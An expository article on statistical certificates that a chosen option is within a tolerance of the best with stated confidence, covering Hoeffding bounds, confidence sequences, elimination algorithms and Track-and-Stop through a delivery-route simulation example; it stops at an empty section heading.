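# Certifying that an AI system's solution is good enough with stated confidence

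## What the guarantee says and how it is computed

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose one candidate from a set when candidates can be judged only by trials with noisy results. Statisticians took up the problem in the 1950s, as Kaufmann and Garivier (2017) recount in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, and its uses now include agriculture, medical trials and computer simulation. Machine-learning researchers study much the same problem as "best-arm identification", where a candidate is called an "arm", after the lever of a slot machine. Both fields have produced stopping rules, which decide from the data so far whether to end the search. Some of these rules end in a certificate, a statement that the chosen candidate meets a stated standard, with a known limit on the chance that the statement is wrong.

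A delivery company might have ten plans for routing its vans, which it tests in a simulator. Each run simulates one random day of orders, traffic and breakdowns and returns a score between 0 (everything late) and 1 (everything on time). Each plan is an option, each run is one evaluation, and the objective is the plan's mean score over all the days the simulator could generate. The company never observes that mean, so it has to estimate it by averaging the scores of single runs, which might be 0.85 and then 0.64 for the same plan.

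The certificate depends on two numbers, a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. The tolerance is how far a plan's mean may fall below the best plan's mean and still count as good enough. If ε = 0.1 and the best plan has a mean of 0.80, any plan with a mean of 0.70 or higher is good enough. The error probability is the largest chance the company accepts of certifying a plan that is not good enough. A δ of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

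The guarantee includes a tolerance because some plans are nearly tied. If two plans have means of 0.800 and 0.799, telling them apart can take a million runs or more, and the company gains almost nothing from knowing which is better. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) therefore distinguishes "correct selection" (picking the true best) from "good selection" (picking something within the tolerance). Many classical procedures guarantee correct selection only if the best option leads all the others by a set margin, while a guarantee of good selection holds even when the lead is smaller.

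### Four standards for "good enough"

A tolerance below the best is only one way to draw the line.

- Within ε of the best: the chosen plan's mean is at most ε below the highest mean among the ten. The company can certify this without knowing the highest mean exactly, but it has to compare the plan with all nine rivals.
- Above a fixed threshold: the plan's mean is at least 0.7, say, whatever the other plans score. One plan that passes is enough, and the company can leave the rest untested.
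- In the top fraction of a reference distribution: if a program can generate new plans without end, the company can ask for a plan that ranks in the top 5% of what the program produces. A plan can hold that rank and still score badly, if nearly everything the program produces is bad.
- Not worth the cost of further search: the company puts a money value on the score and a price on each run, and stops when more runs would cost more than the improvement they bring on average. Chick and colleagues group such procedures under the name "economics of selection".

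The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for a search that ends once an option reaches a set aspiration level. Writers now also apply it to human or artificial agents that settle for good enough.

A plan can meet one standard and fail another. If the ten plans have means between 0.30 and 0.38, every one of them is within 0.1 of the best, but none reaches a threshold of 0.7. The cost-based standard differs more fundamentally from the rest because the company sets neither ε nor δ in advance. Chick and colleagues consider this an advantage because they see no good reason to use the same δ for observations that cost a hundredth of a cent and observations that cost $100,000. But someone then has to put computing time and late deliveries (or, in medicine, trial costs and patients' health) on a single scale. The search ends by weighing these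 against each other, with no error rate guaranteed in advance.

### A certificate is weaker than a proof of optimality

Optimization software also provides a guarantee when it ends a search, but of a different kind. If there were no noise and a known formula gave the cost of every route, a solver could compute a bound that no plan can beat, and stop when its best plan reached that bound or came within 1% of it. This guarantee is proved mathematically, so it carries no error probability, and it covers plans that the solver never examined individually.

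That kind of proof needs a formula for the objective. A statistical certificate needs only simulator runs and their scores, so it suits problems where nobody can write the objective down. In exchange, the company must accept a probability of up to δ that the certificate is wrong. More runs can make δ as small as the company likes but can't bring it to zero, because a somewhat worse plan could usually produce the same finite record of scores as a good plan, only with lower probability.

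### What the 95% refers to

The probability describes how often the procedure errs, since the ten plans have fixed means, which the company does not know, and only the simulated days vary. If the company repeated the whole exercise a thousand times with fresh simulated days and δ = 0.05, it should expect no more than about fifty wrong certificates. This has to hold whatever the ten means are. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, include this requirement in their definition, which says that the probability of error must be at most δ on every problem in the class under study.

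Once an exercise has been run, its plan is either good enough or not, and the theory assigns no probability to either possibility. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls it the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" to treat something known before the data came in (this method works 95% of the time) as something known afterwards (this result is 95% likely to be right). According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, such misreadings are common in every population that researchers have studied, including people with long experience. Even the long-run figure holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct, an easily forgotten condition that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* spells out.

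The difference can be large in practice. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) gives the example of a company that tests many changes to its product, of which 30% have a real effect. The test wrongly passes 5% of the changes that do nothing and detects about 85% of those that do something. As a result, about 12% of the changes that pass do nothing. A manager who read the 5% as the chance that a given success is false would be off by a factor of more than two. A procedure that always ends by naming a plan doesn't have this problem on average, since at most 5% of its certificates are wrong in the long run. The problem can arise when a procedure can decline to certify, as a threshold test can, because the 5% then applies to all the bad candidates tested, while the certificates form a smaller group.

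A certificate about a mean also doesn't guarantee the result on any single day, and a plan with a mean of 0.8 can still have bad days. The same limitation applies in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026), where a language model's answers to one question vary from draw to draw. The paper's procedure samples answers until it can certify that the share of invalid ones is below a set limit, then passes the next answer to the user. That answer may still be invalid, because the certificate covers only how often the model's answers fail.

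Anyone who wants a probability for this particular plan needs Bayesian statistics. The company would start with a prior, a probability distribution over what the ten means might be, and update it after each run to get a posterior. It could then conclude that plan 7 has a 96% chance of being within 0.1 of the best. *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification* (2019) gives a stopping rule of this type, which ends the runs when the posterior probability that the recommended option is best exceeds a threshold close to 1. This kind of probability is usually what people want to know, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

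A Bayesian guarantee limits the error rate averaged over a prior on problems, while an ordinary (frequentist) guarantee limits it on every problem. If a procedure errs at most 5% of the time on every problem, it errs at most 5% of the time on average, so a frequentist certificate is also a Bayesian one. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) proves that every procedure that meets the frequentist standard for naming the single best option is suboptimal by the Bayesian one. The frequentist procedure needs an enormous number of runs whenever two options are almost level, but under the prior such cases are rare enough that a procedure can get them wrong and still meet the Bayesian standard. The procedure with fewer runs is therefore the better choice for someone who trusts the prior, but anyone who has to rely on a certificate from a company whose prior they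 don't share has good reason to ask for the frequentist guarantee.

### One plan, 185 runs

The basic calculation concerns a single plan. The company runs it n times and takes the average. How far can that average be from the true mean μ? Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives an answer that assumes only that the runs are independent, share the same mean and give scores between 0 and 1:

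P(|average − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. The result is a margin of error: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of μ. Solving for n instead gives the number of runs, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²). For a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69, and 3.69 / 0.02 is about 184.4, so 185 runs are enough.

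Narrowing the margin requires far more additional runs than raising the confidence. Halving the margin from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of runs, from 185 to 738. Cutting the error probability δ by a factor of ten, from 5% to 0.5%, raises it only from 185 to 300, because the number of runs depends on δ logarithmically.

The inequality is also cautious because it has to cover the noisiest possible simulator, one that returns 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When scores cluster more tightly, formulas that estimate the spread from the data can give a smaller margin. Ramdas's tutorial *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)* presents one of these, the empirical Bernstein bound, alongside Hoeffding's. At 185 runs, the empirical Bernstein bound gives a margin of about 0.08 if the standard deviation is 0.1. Its advantage disappears at a standard deviation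 of 0.2 because the formula includes a penalty for estimating the spread.

Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing its plan's mean, so with ten plans the chance that at least one interval misses could be as high as 50%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events depend on each other. Allowing each plan an error probability of only δ/10 = 0.005 therefore keeps the chance of any miss to at most 5%. Each plan then needs 300 runs, 3,000 in all, and with 95% confidence all ten averages are simultaneously within 0.1 of their means.

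### Checking after every run breaks the guarantee

All of this assumes that the company chose n before it began. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they like them.

Suppose the company wants a plan with a mean above 0.7, and the one it is testing has a mean of exactly 0.7. After every run, it recomputes the ordinary 95% interval and stops as soon as the whole interval lies above 0.7. The chance of wrongly stopping at any single check is small, but every check is another opportunity for the error, so the chance of making it at some point is larger.

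*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the chance of at least one false alarm in a medical trial of two equally good treatments, with an ordinary 5% significance test at each look. The chance is 19% with ten looks, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. It tends to 100% as the number of looks increases, though it grows more slowly than the union bound because successive looks share most of their data. Hoeffding's interval is wider than the one behind Pocock's figures, so it fails later, but it still fails because of the law of the iterated logarithm. The largest swings of a running average shrink in proportion to √(ln ln n / n), very slightly more slowly than the interval, which narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so a swing eventually falls outside the interval.

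Statisticians have long complained about this. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the complaint to William Feller, who in 1940 saw the practice in research on extra-sensory perception. Francis Anscombe later named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Even so, in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. The researcher who led a well-known study of "power posing" did the same, and recalled that "it seemed like saving money". Stopping early does save money, so the company with the simulator has the same incentive.

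One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter test at each one. Pocock calculated that with ten planned looks, testing at about the 1% level each time keeps the overall error at 5%. This works for a committee that meets twice a year, but a search may be checked after every run and have no planned end. The overall error then has to stay within its limit over infinitely many looks.

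The union bound can manage even that, as long as the shares add up to δ. Give the look after run n the share δ/(n(n+1)), which makes the shares δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on. Since 1/(n(n+1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n+1), each term cancels part of the next and the whole infinite series sums to exactly δ. Putting the smaller share into Hoeffding's formula gives the margin at look n:

√( ln(2n(n+1)/δ) / (2n) )

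At n = 185 and δ = 0.05, being allowed to check the results after every run raises the logarithm from 3.69 to about 14.1 and roughly doubles the margin, from 0.10 to 0.20. To bring the margin back to 0.10, the company needs 861 runs instead of 185.

### Confidence sequences

The repaired intervals are an example of a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the 95% guarantee covers the whole series, whereas for ordinary intervals it covers only each n taken separately. The guarantee therefore holds whenever the company stops and for whatever reason, including that the results look good, that the money ran out, or that someone chose run 140 as the stopping point afterwards. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

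Splitting δ with the union bound is a crude way to build one, because it treats each look as a separate risk when most of the data are the same from one look to the next. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a tighter formula. For scores between 0 and 1 it comes to

average ± 0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n )

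| 95% interval for one plan | Valid at every look? | Margin after 185 runs | Runs for a margin of 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding, n chosen in advance | No | 0.10 | 185 |
| Hoeffding with share δ/(n(n+1)) | Yes | 0.20 | 861 |
| Formula of Howard and colleagues | Yes | 0.15 | 416 |

The double logarithm grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice, and by the law of the iterated logarithm no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate. For practical use, Howard and colleagues recommend narrower versions that are harder to write down. One of these stays less than twice as wide as the textbook fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size. For data with no known upper and lower limits, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) built confidence sequences on the central limit theorem. These sequences need weaker assumptions but hold only approximately,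 in large samples.

Whether the extra width is worthwhile depends on how much the company knows beforehand. If a plan is averaging 0.95 and the threshold is 0.7, the company can certify it after 63 runs using the formula in the last row of the table. A fixed design with a margin of 0.25 would need only 30 runs, but the company would have to guess in advance that the plan was that good.

The tighter constructions rest on Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. For example, if a gambler starts with $1, plays only fair games and never borrows, the chance that her wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long she plays. If the chance were higher, she could plan to stop at $20 and would leave with more than $1 on average, which fair games don't allow.

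Ramdas turns this into a confidence sequence by setting up one game for every candidate value m of the plan's mean. In game m the gambler bets on whether scores will be above or below m, and a score X multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(X − m), where λ is the size of her bet, chosen before the run and small enough that she can't go into debt. If m is the true mean, the game is fair and she probably never reaches $20, but if m is wrong, a sensible bettor makes money. So the company strikes out each m whose game reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. For example, if m = 0.5 and λ stays at 1, each score of 0.8 multiplies her wealth by 1.3, so after twelve such scores she has about $23 and the company strikes out 0.5. The true mean is struck out only if she reaches $20 in a fair game, and Ville's inequality caps the chance of that at 5% for all looks together.

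Ramdas and colleagues write that peeking does no harm in a Bayesian analysis when the prior expresses what the statistician believed beforehand, and that trouble starts with default priors chosen for convenience. Schultzberg and Frånberg agree that the posterior remains a coherent belief under any stopping rule, but find no limit on the error rate. With a flat prior, stopping the first time the posterior probability of an improvement passes 95% is exactly the same as naive peeking. Both positions are right, because a belief can be coherent without the error rate being controlled. A Bayesian can have both by using the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit "there is an effect" than "there is none". When there is no effect, the Bayes factor behaves like the gambler's wealth, so a rule that declares an effect only once it reaches 20 raises false alarms at most 5% of the time,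 however often anyone looks.

### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

With a confidence sequence, the company can set δ and decide when to stop based on the data. Researchers call this fixed-confidence search. The number of evaluations needed before the certificate can be issued is called the sample complexity, and bandit algorithms are designed to reduce it by choosing which option to test next. In fixed-budget search, the company instead sets the number of runs, say 1,850 for all ten plans, and tries to minimize the chance of a poor choice.

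Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* that only fixed-confidence search has to certify its answer. Fixed-budget methods do have theoretical error bounds. For Successive Rejects, one such method, the chance of missing the best of K options after B evaluations is at most K² · exp(−B/H). H measures how hard the problem is and depends on the gaps between the options' true means. The company bought a simulator because it doesn't know those gaps, so it can't calculate the bound or say how sure it is of its chosen plan, even though that plan may well be the best.

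The evaluations needed to find a good option are therefore counted separately from those needed to certify it. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that finding one never takes many more evaluations than finding and certifying it. They take any fixed-confidence method whose sample complexity is A · ln(1/δ), where A is a constant that depends on the problem, and turn it into a fixed-budget method that needs about A · ln(A/δ) · ln ln(1/δ) evaluations. The new method splits its budget into stages. The first stage runs the original method with a very strict δ and cuts it off if it hasn't stopped by the end of that stage's share. Each later stage relaxes δ, and the new method keeps the first answer it gets. The extra logarithmic factors can't all be removed, because fixed-budget methods are known to need one on some problems.

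It is much less clear exactly how much sampling fixed-budget search requires. Qin (2022) notes in *Open Problem* that Garivier and Kaufmann had completely characterized the sampling required for fixed confidence in the limit of small δ, but that even the right form of the answer was unknown for fixed budgets. Balagopalan and colleagues leave that question open.

A company with a fixed budget can still have a certificate if it decides beforehand how to divide its runs among the plans. The budget then determines the margin. For example, with 185 runs on each of the ten plans, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee with 95% confidence that all ten averages are within 0.13 of their true means.

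## Finding an option within a set distance of the best

Suppose the delivery company wants a plan within ε of the best of its ten, with an error probability of at most δ. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, call a procedure that achieves this "(ε, δ)-PAC", short for "probably approximately correct". When ε = 0, the task is to name the single best option. Bechhofer posed that version for normally distributed data in 1954, as Chen and Li (2015) recount in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*.

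Garivier and Kaufmann split such a procedure into three parts. A sampling rule chooses which plan to run next, possibly based on the scores so far. A stopping rule ends the search, and a recommendation rule then names a plan, nearly always the one with the highest average score. The parts can be designed separately. Some stopping rules keep the error probability below δ under any sampling rule, so a poor sampling rule wastes runs but doesn't make false certificates more common.

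### Equal runs for every option

The simplest method runs every plan the same number of times, n, and picks the highest average. To see how large n has to be, suppose that every average lies within ε/2 of its plan's mean. Then

winner's mean ≥ winner's average − ε/2 ≥ best plan's average − ε/2 ≥ best plan's mean − ε

The middle step holds because the winner has the highest average. So the company needs a margin of ε/2 on all K plans at once. Giving each plan a share δ/K of the error probability and putting both numbers into Hoeffding's inequality yields

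n = 2 · ln(2K/δ) / ε²

For ten plans, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(400) is about 5.99, so n is 1,199 runs per plan, or 11,990 in all. The 1,199 runs are about four times the 300 per plan needed to put every average within 0.1 of its mean. More runs are needed because a comparison involves two averages and both can be off, so each must be within half the tolerance, 0.05, of its mean.

As with a single plan, increasing precision takes far more runs than increasing confidence. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs per plan to 4,794, while cutting δ tenfold adds only about 38%. The number of runs per plan grows slowly as the list gets longer. With 1,000 plans, each would need 2,120 runs, or about 2.1 million in total.

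Slightly fewer runs are enough if the company only needs to choose a plan. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer, 2020) points out that the choice goes wrong only if the best plan's average is too low or a bad plan's average is too high. Errors in the other direction are harmless, and leaving them out of the calculation replaces ln(2K/δ) with ln(K/δ), so 1,060 runs per plan suffice. However, this calculation doesn't guarantee that the winner's average is close to its true mean.

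The weakness of equal sampling is that the scores don't affect how many runs each plan gets, so a plan that has averaged 0.2 over its first 200 runs will still get another 999 runs.

### Dropping options along the way

Successive Elimination, one of two algorithms that Even-Dar and colleagues introduced to fix this, runs every surviving plan once per round. After each round, it computes an anytime-valid interval around each plan's average and drops any plan whose interval lies entirely below the leader's. As long as all the intervals are correct, it never drops the best plan. A plan whose mean is Δ below the best survives for on the order of ln(K/(δΔ))/Δ² rounds, so a plan that is 0.4 behind lasts roughly one-sixteenth as many rounds as one that is 0.1 behind. If the company accepts a tolerance of ε, it can also stop once every survivor has had enough runs to show that the leader is within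 ε of the best.

If all ten plans are nearly equally good, none drops out early, and the number of samples per plan still grows with ln K. The other algorithm, Median Elimination, removes the ln K factor. It works in rounds, each with its own tolerance and error probability.

1. Set ε₁ = ε/4 and δ₁ = δ/2.
2. Run every plan 4 · ln(3/δ₁) / ε₁² times.
3. Discard every plan whose average is below the median, which is about half the list.
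4. Multiply the tolerance by 3/4 and the error probability by 1/2, and repeat with the survivors until one is left.

Each round may eliminate the best remaining plan and keep a slightly worse one. These losses in quality add up to at most ε/4 · (1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + …) = ε, and the error probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + … = δ.

It remains to show that the first round fails with probability at most δ₁, where failing means that every survivor is bad, or more than ε₁ worse than the best plan. Each plan is run enough times that its average is too low by ε₁/2 or more with probability at most δ₁/3, and too high by that much with probability at most δ₁/3. If the best plan's average isn't too low, a bad plan can rank ahead of it only if the bad plan's average is too high, so the expected number of bad plans ahead is at most Kδ₁/3. The round can then fail only if at least K/2 bad plans are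 ahead. By Markov's inequality, a count with an average of m reaches c or more with probability at most m/c, which here is (Kδ₁/3)/(K/2) = 2δ₁/3. Adding the probability of at most δ₁/3 that the best plan's average is too low gives a total of at most δ₁.

This cancellation removes the log K factor. Equal sampling needs all K averages to be right at once, so each plan's share of δ has to shrink as the list grows. Median Elimination still works when many bad plans score well by chance, as long as they make up less than half the list, so a fixed error probability per plan is enough.

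In each round, the tolerance shrinks to 3/4 of its previous value, which multiplies the runs per plan by 16/9, but the number of plans halves. Each round therefore needs about 8/9 as many runs as the one before, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The total over all rounds stays finite, on the order of (K/ε²) · ln(1/δ) runs.

The constants are very large, however. For the delivery company, ε₁ and δ₁ are both 0.025, and the first round alone takes 4 · ln(120) / 0.000625, or about 30,600 runs per plan. Equal sampling needs only 1,199 runs per plan in total. Part of the excess is avoidable, since the proof would still hold with half as many runs, but most of it comes from starting with a quarter of the tolerance. Hassidim and colleagues calculate that equal sampling takes fewer runs whenever there are fewer than 2^1500 options.

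Hassidim and colleagues' own algorithm removes many more options in each round, keeping only slightly more than a fraction δ of them. This is still safe on a very long list, because the share of options with high averages due to luck is very close to its expected value. The algorithm needs at most 18K · ln(1/δ)/ε² samples for any δ below 0.05, and the number approaches 2K · ln(1/δ)/ε² as the list grows. Even so, they use equal sampling for lists of fewer than 100,000 options, so getting rid of ln K has no practical value for ten plans.

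### How few runs could be enough

*The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that, in the worst case, even a cleverer procedure can't avoid sampling every option. With ε = 0.1, the argument starts from a case in which plan 1 has a mean of 0.6 and the other nine have means just under 0.5, so only plan 1 is good enough. If plan 7's mean were instead just over 0.7, plan 1 would no longer be good enough, and the procedure would have to name plan 7.

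The two cases differ only in the scores of plan 7, so runs of the other plans don't help to distinguish them. A procedure that seldom ran plan 7 would collect almost the same data in both cases and would usually give the same answer, which would be wrong in one of them. The same argument applies to each of the other eight plans, so each of these nine needs its own batch of runs, on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε². The total has the same form as the number of runs Median Elimination uses.

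Mannor and Tsitsiklis establish how the required number of runs grows, but their constants are as loose as Median Elimination's and understate that number instead of overstating it. They state the theorem only for δ below about 0.0046, and at δ = 0.004 and ε = 0.1 the proof shows only that barely more than one run per plan is necessary. They also consider a company that knows the list of means in advance but not which mean belongs to which plan. The expected number of runs then falls to the order of (K + ln(1/δ))/ε², because the company needs the additional runs for higher confidence only once instead of once per plan.

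A worst-case bound is of limited use to a company whose plans happen to be easy to tell apart. Garivier and Kaufmann give a lower bound for each particular set of means μ, in the version of the problem where ε = 0 and one option is strictly best. Any procedure that errs with probability at most δ on every such problem needs, on average, at least

T\* · kl(δ, 1 − δ) runs, where 1/T\* = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ · d(μₐ, λₐ)

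The symbols have the following meanings.

- λ is an alternative set of means, in which some other option is best.
- wₐ is the share of all runs that go to option a.
- d(μₐ, λₐ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one run of option a provides against λ when μ is the truth. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, it equals (μₐ − λₐ)²/(2σ²).
- kl(δ, 1 − δ) is the amount of evidence that an error probability of δ requires. It is 2.65 for δ = 0.05 and close to ln(1/δ) when δ is small.

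The inner minimum finds the most confusable alternative, which is the incorrect set of option values that the data will take longest to rule out. This alternative changes only the values of the leader and one rival, lowering the leader's and raising the rival's until they are equal. The shared value is closer to the original value of whichever of the two has had more runs, because the data pin down that value more precisely. The outer maximum then divides the runs so that evidence against this alternative builds up as fast as possible. At the best division, all the rivals are equally hard to rule out.

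With two options and normally distributed scores, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let the means differ by Δ, and give the first option a share w of the runs. The most confusable alternative puts both means at wμ₁ + (1 − w)μ₂, and each run provides on average w(1 − w)Δ²/(2σ²) of evidence against it. This is largest at w = 1/2, where it equals Δ²/(8σ²). So T\* = 8σ²/Δ², and the expected number of runs is at least

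(8σ²/Δ²) · kl(δ, 1 − δ)

If σ = 0.2, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 85 runs for the two plans together. If the means are 0.800 and 0.799, it comes to about 848,000.

A tolerance of ε avoids most of those runs. Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann (2023), in *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond*, add ε to every gap in the bound. A certificate that allows for ε is false only if another option is more than ε better than the chosen plan, so to make it false, the gap between the two means has to change by Δ + ε instead of Δ. With ε = 0.1, the nearly tied pair needs fewer than 100 runs by this measure, which is exact only as δ goes to zero. On a longer list, each option adds on the order of 1/Δ² or 1/ε² runs, whichever is smaller.

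The limit of small δ matters in the exact problem too. Farrell proved in 1964 that a procedure that doesn't know the gap Δ in advance needs on the order of ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ² runs for some arbitrarily small gaps. The double logarithm again comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. Chen and Li prove that a further factor of ln ln K can be unavoidable on long lists. Garivier and Kaufmann's bound contains neither term, so it understates the number of runs needed when δ stays at 5% and the gaps become very small.

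### Track-and-Stop

The lower bound also gives the ideal way to divide runs among the options. In one of Garivier and Kaufmann's examples, four options succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4, and the ideal shares are about 42%, 39%, 14% and 6%. The top two get most of the runs because the best option is hardest to tell apart from the second-best.

These shares depend on the true means, so they are unknown at the start. Track-and-Stop, Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, computes them from the current averages, gives the next run to the option furthest behind its share, and updates the averages. An unlucky start could make a good option look poor, and it would then get no more runs to correct its average. To prevent this, the procedure gives priority to any option that has had fewer than about √t − K/2 of the first t runs.

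Its stopping rule is a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood of a set of means is the probability (or probability density) that those means give to the scores actually observed. For the leader a and a rival b, the procedure finds the highest likelihood available if a is at least as good as b, divides it by the highest available if b is at least as good as a, and takes the logarithm. For normally distributed scores, with Nₐ and N_b runs of the two options, the result is

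Z = (average of a − average of b)² / ( 2σ² · (1/Nₐ + 1/N_b) )

The search ends when Z exceeds a threshold for every rival, so the rival with the smallest Z determines when the search ends. That rival corresponds to the most confusable alternative, calculated from the averages instead of the unknown means. With a suitable threshold, the expected number of runs divided by ln(1/δ) tends to T\* as δ goes to zero, and no valid procedure can achieve a lower limit.

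To allow a tolerance, the company adds ε to the difference between the averages before squaring it. Jourdan and colleagues give a threshold that keeps this rule (ε, δ)-PAC under any sampling rule. For scores between 0 and 1 and equal runs n for each plan, the rule comes down to stopping once

n · (lead + ε)² ≥ c

where "lead" is how far the top average is ahead of the next one. For ten plans at 95% confidence, c is about 18, and it grows extremely slowly with the number of runs. The table shows roughly when each method would finish if the averages were close to the means.

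| Runs per plan (K = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) | All ten plans level | Best leads by 0.1 | Best leads by 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sampling, n fixed in advance | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| Median Elimination, first round only | 30,600 | 30,600 | 30,600 |
| Likelihood-ratio rule, equal runs | about 1,800 | about 450 | about 70 |

When the plans are equally good, the adaptive rule needs about 50% more runs than the fixed design, because it has to remain valid every time the results are checked. But it finishes very early when one plan is clearly ahead, and the company doesn't have to guess beforehand which case it is in. Running some plans more often than others can save more runs.

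How many runs Track-and-Stop saves depends heavily on the threshold. For the example with four options and δ = 0.1, the lower bound is about 1,740 runs. In simulations, Track-and-Stop took 4,052 on average, while a racing method that drops options by comparing confidence intervals took 9,590. Evidence in this example builds up at about one unit per 990 runs, so stopping after 4,052 implies a threshold of a little over 4. This fits ln((ln t + 1)/δ), a threshold that Garivier and Kaufmann found over-cautious in simulations, although no proof covered it. Under the threshold they could prove, ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), the same search would take about 13,500 runs. Equal sampling, the crudest method, would need about 14,000 with a tolerance of 0.05. So if the company insists on a proven threshold, a procedure that is optimal in the limit can save very few runs over equal sampling at 90% confidence.

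*Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (2018) lowered the proven thresholds, but a sizeable gap remains. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, splits the gap between the lower bounds and the number of runs actually used into separate terms and measures them on real data, including the accuracies of trained machine-learning models. When the task is to identify the best of those models, the largest term usually comes from requiring the procedure to be correct on every possible problem. A rule built for the hardest cases errs much less often than δ on most others, so it uses extra runs to reach accuracy that isn't needed. Balsubramani cautions that the method overestimates this term, so its exact size is uncertain.

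Jourdan and colleagues also propose a simpler sampling rule. At each step it runs either the leader, which is the plan with the highest average, or the challenger, which is the rival with the weakest evidence against it. The tolerance is part of how that evidence is calculated. If the company sets the tolerance too low, the rule performs badly because it keeps returning to the current favorites. The rule uses neither δ nor a total budget, so the company can ask for its current recommendation at any time. For normally distributed scores and the right tolerance, it matches the lower bound in the limit of small δ.

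Exact ties are a problem for any method without a tolerance, because no amount of data can show that one of two equal plans is better. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) handles ties by testing whether a group of M options beats all the rest, then choosing one of the group at random. Other papers adapt the likelihood-ratio rule to new settings. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) applies it to options that share features, so that running one also gives information about others. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) still combines the rule with tracking, for problems where each choice also produces an observable context.

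### The winner's average is too high

If the company estimates its plan's score using the same average that led it to choose the plan, the estimate will be too high on average.

The reason is easiest to see when every plan is sampled equally. The winner's sample average is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, so its expected value is at least the highest true mean on the list. The winner's own true mean can't exceed that highest mean. Therefore, unless one plan is certain to win, the winner's sample average overstates its true mean in expectation.

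Suppose all ten plans have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and each gets 20 runs. The highest of the ten averages will typically be about 0.77. With 1,199 runs each, it will be about 0.71, so the bias shrinks, but ordinary confidence intervals don't correct for the bias that remains. A textbook 95% interval around the winner of ten tied plans misses the mean about 22% of the time, nearly always by being too high. The miss rate rises with the number of plans, because it becomes more likely that at least one average is far too high by chance.

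The certificate is unaffected because it concerns the winner's distance from the best plan, and the proof already allowed for lucky averages. But the winning score can be misleading as an estimate of performance, for instance when someone uses it to check whether the plan reaches 0.7.

One repair is to use a joint bound on all ten plans. After 1,199 runs per plan, all ten averages are within 0.05 of their means with 95% confidence. This covers whichever plan wins, so the company can report the winning average plus or minus 0.05 without further runs. The total risk of an error in either the choice or the score is at most 5%. For a plan named in advance, the same number of runs would give a narrower margin of 0.04. If the company stops adaptively, it can get a joint bound from a confidence sequence for each plan, each with an error probability of δ/10.

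Not every valid stopping rule provides such intervals. The smaller design, with 1,060 runs, doesn't account for overestimates of the best plan because they can't cause a bad choice, but they can inflate the plan's score. *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* makes the same point about its improved thresholds, which guarantee the choice without giving valid intervals for the means. A company can therefore soundly certify that its plan is within 0.1 of the best without being able to soundly state how good the plan is.

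The other fix is to collect fresh data. After choosing a plan, the company runs it on 738 new simulated days and reports only the new average, which is within 0.05 of the plan's true mean with 95% confidence. Because the company chose the plan before seeing these scores, selection doesn't bias the new average, however many plans the company compared and however it chose among them. This second statement has its own error probability. If both statements must hold together with 95% confidence, the company can allow a 2.5% error probability for each, which raises the number of fresh runs to 877.

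### What the theorems assume

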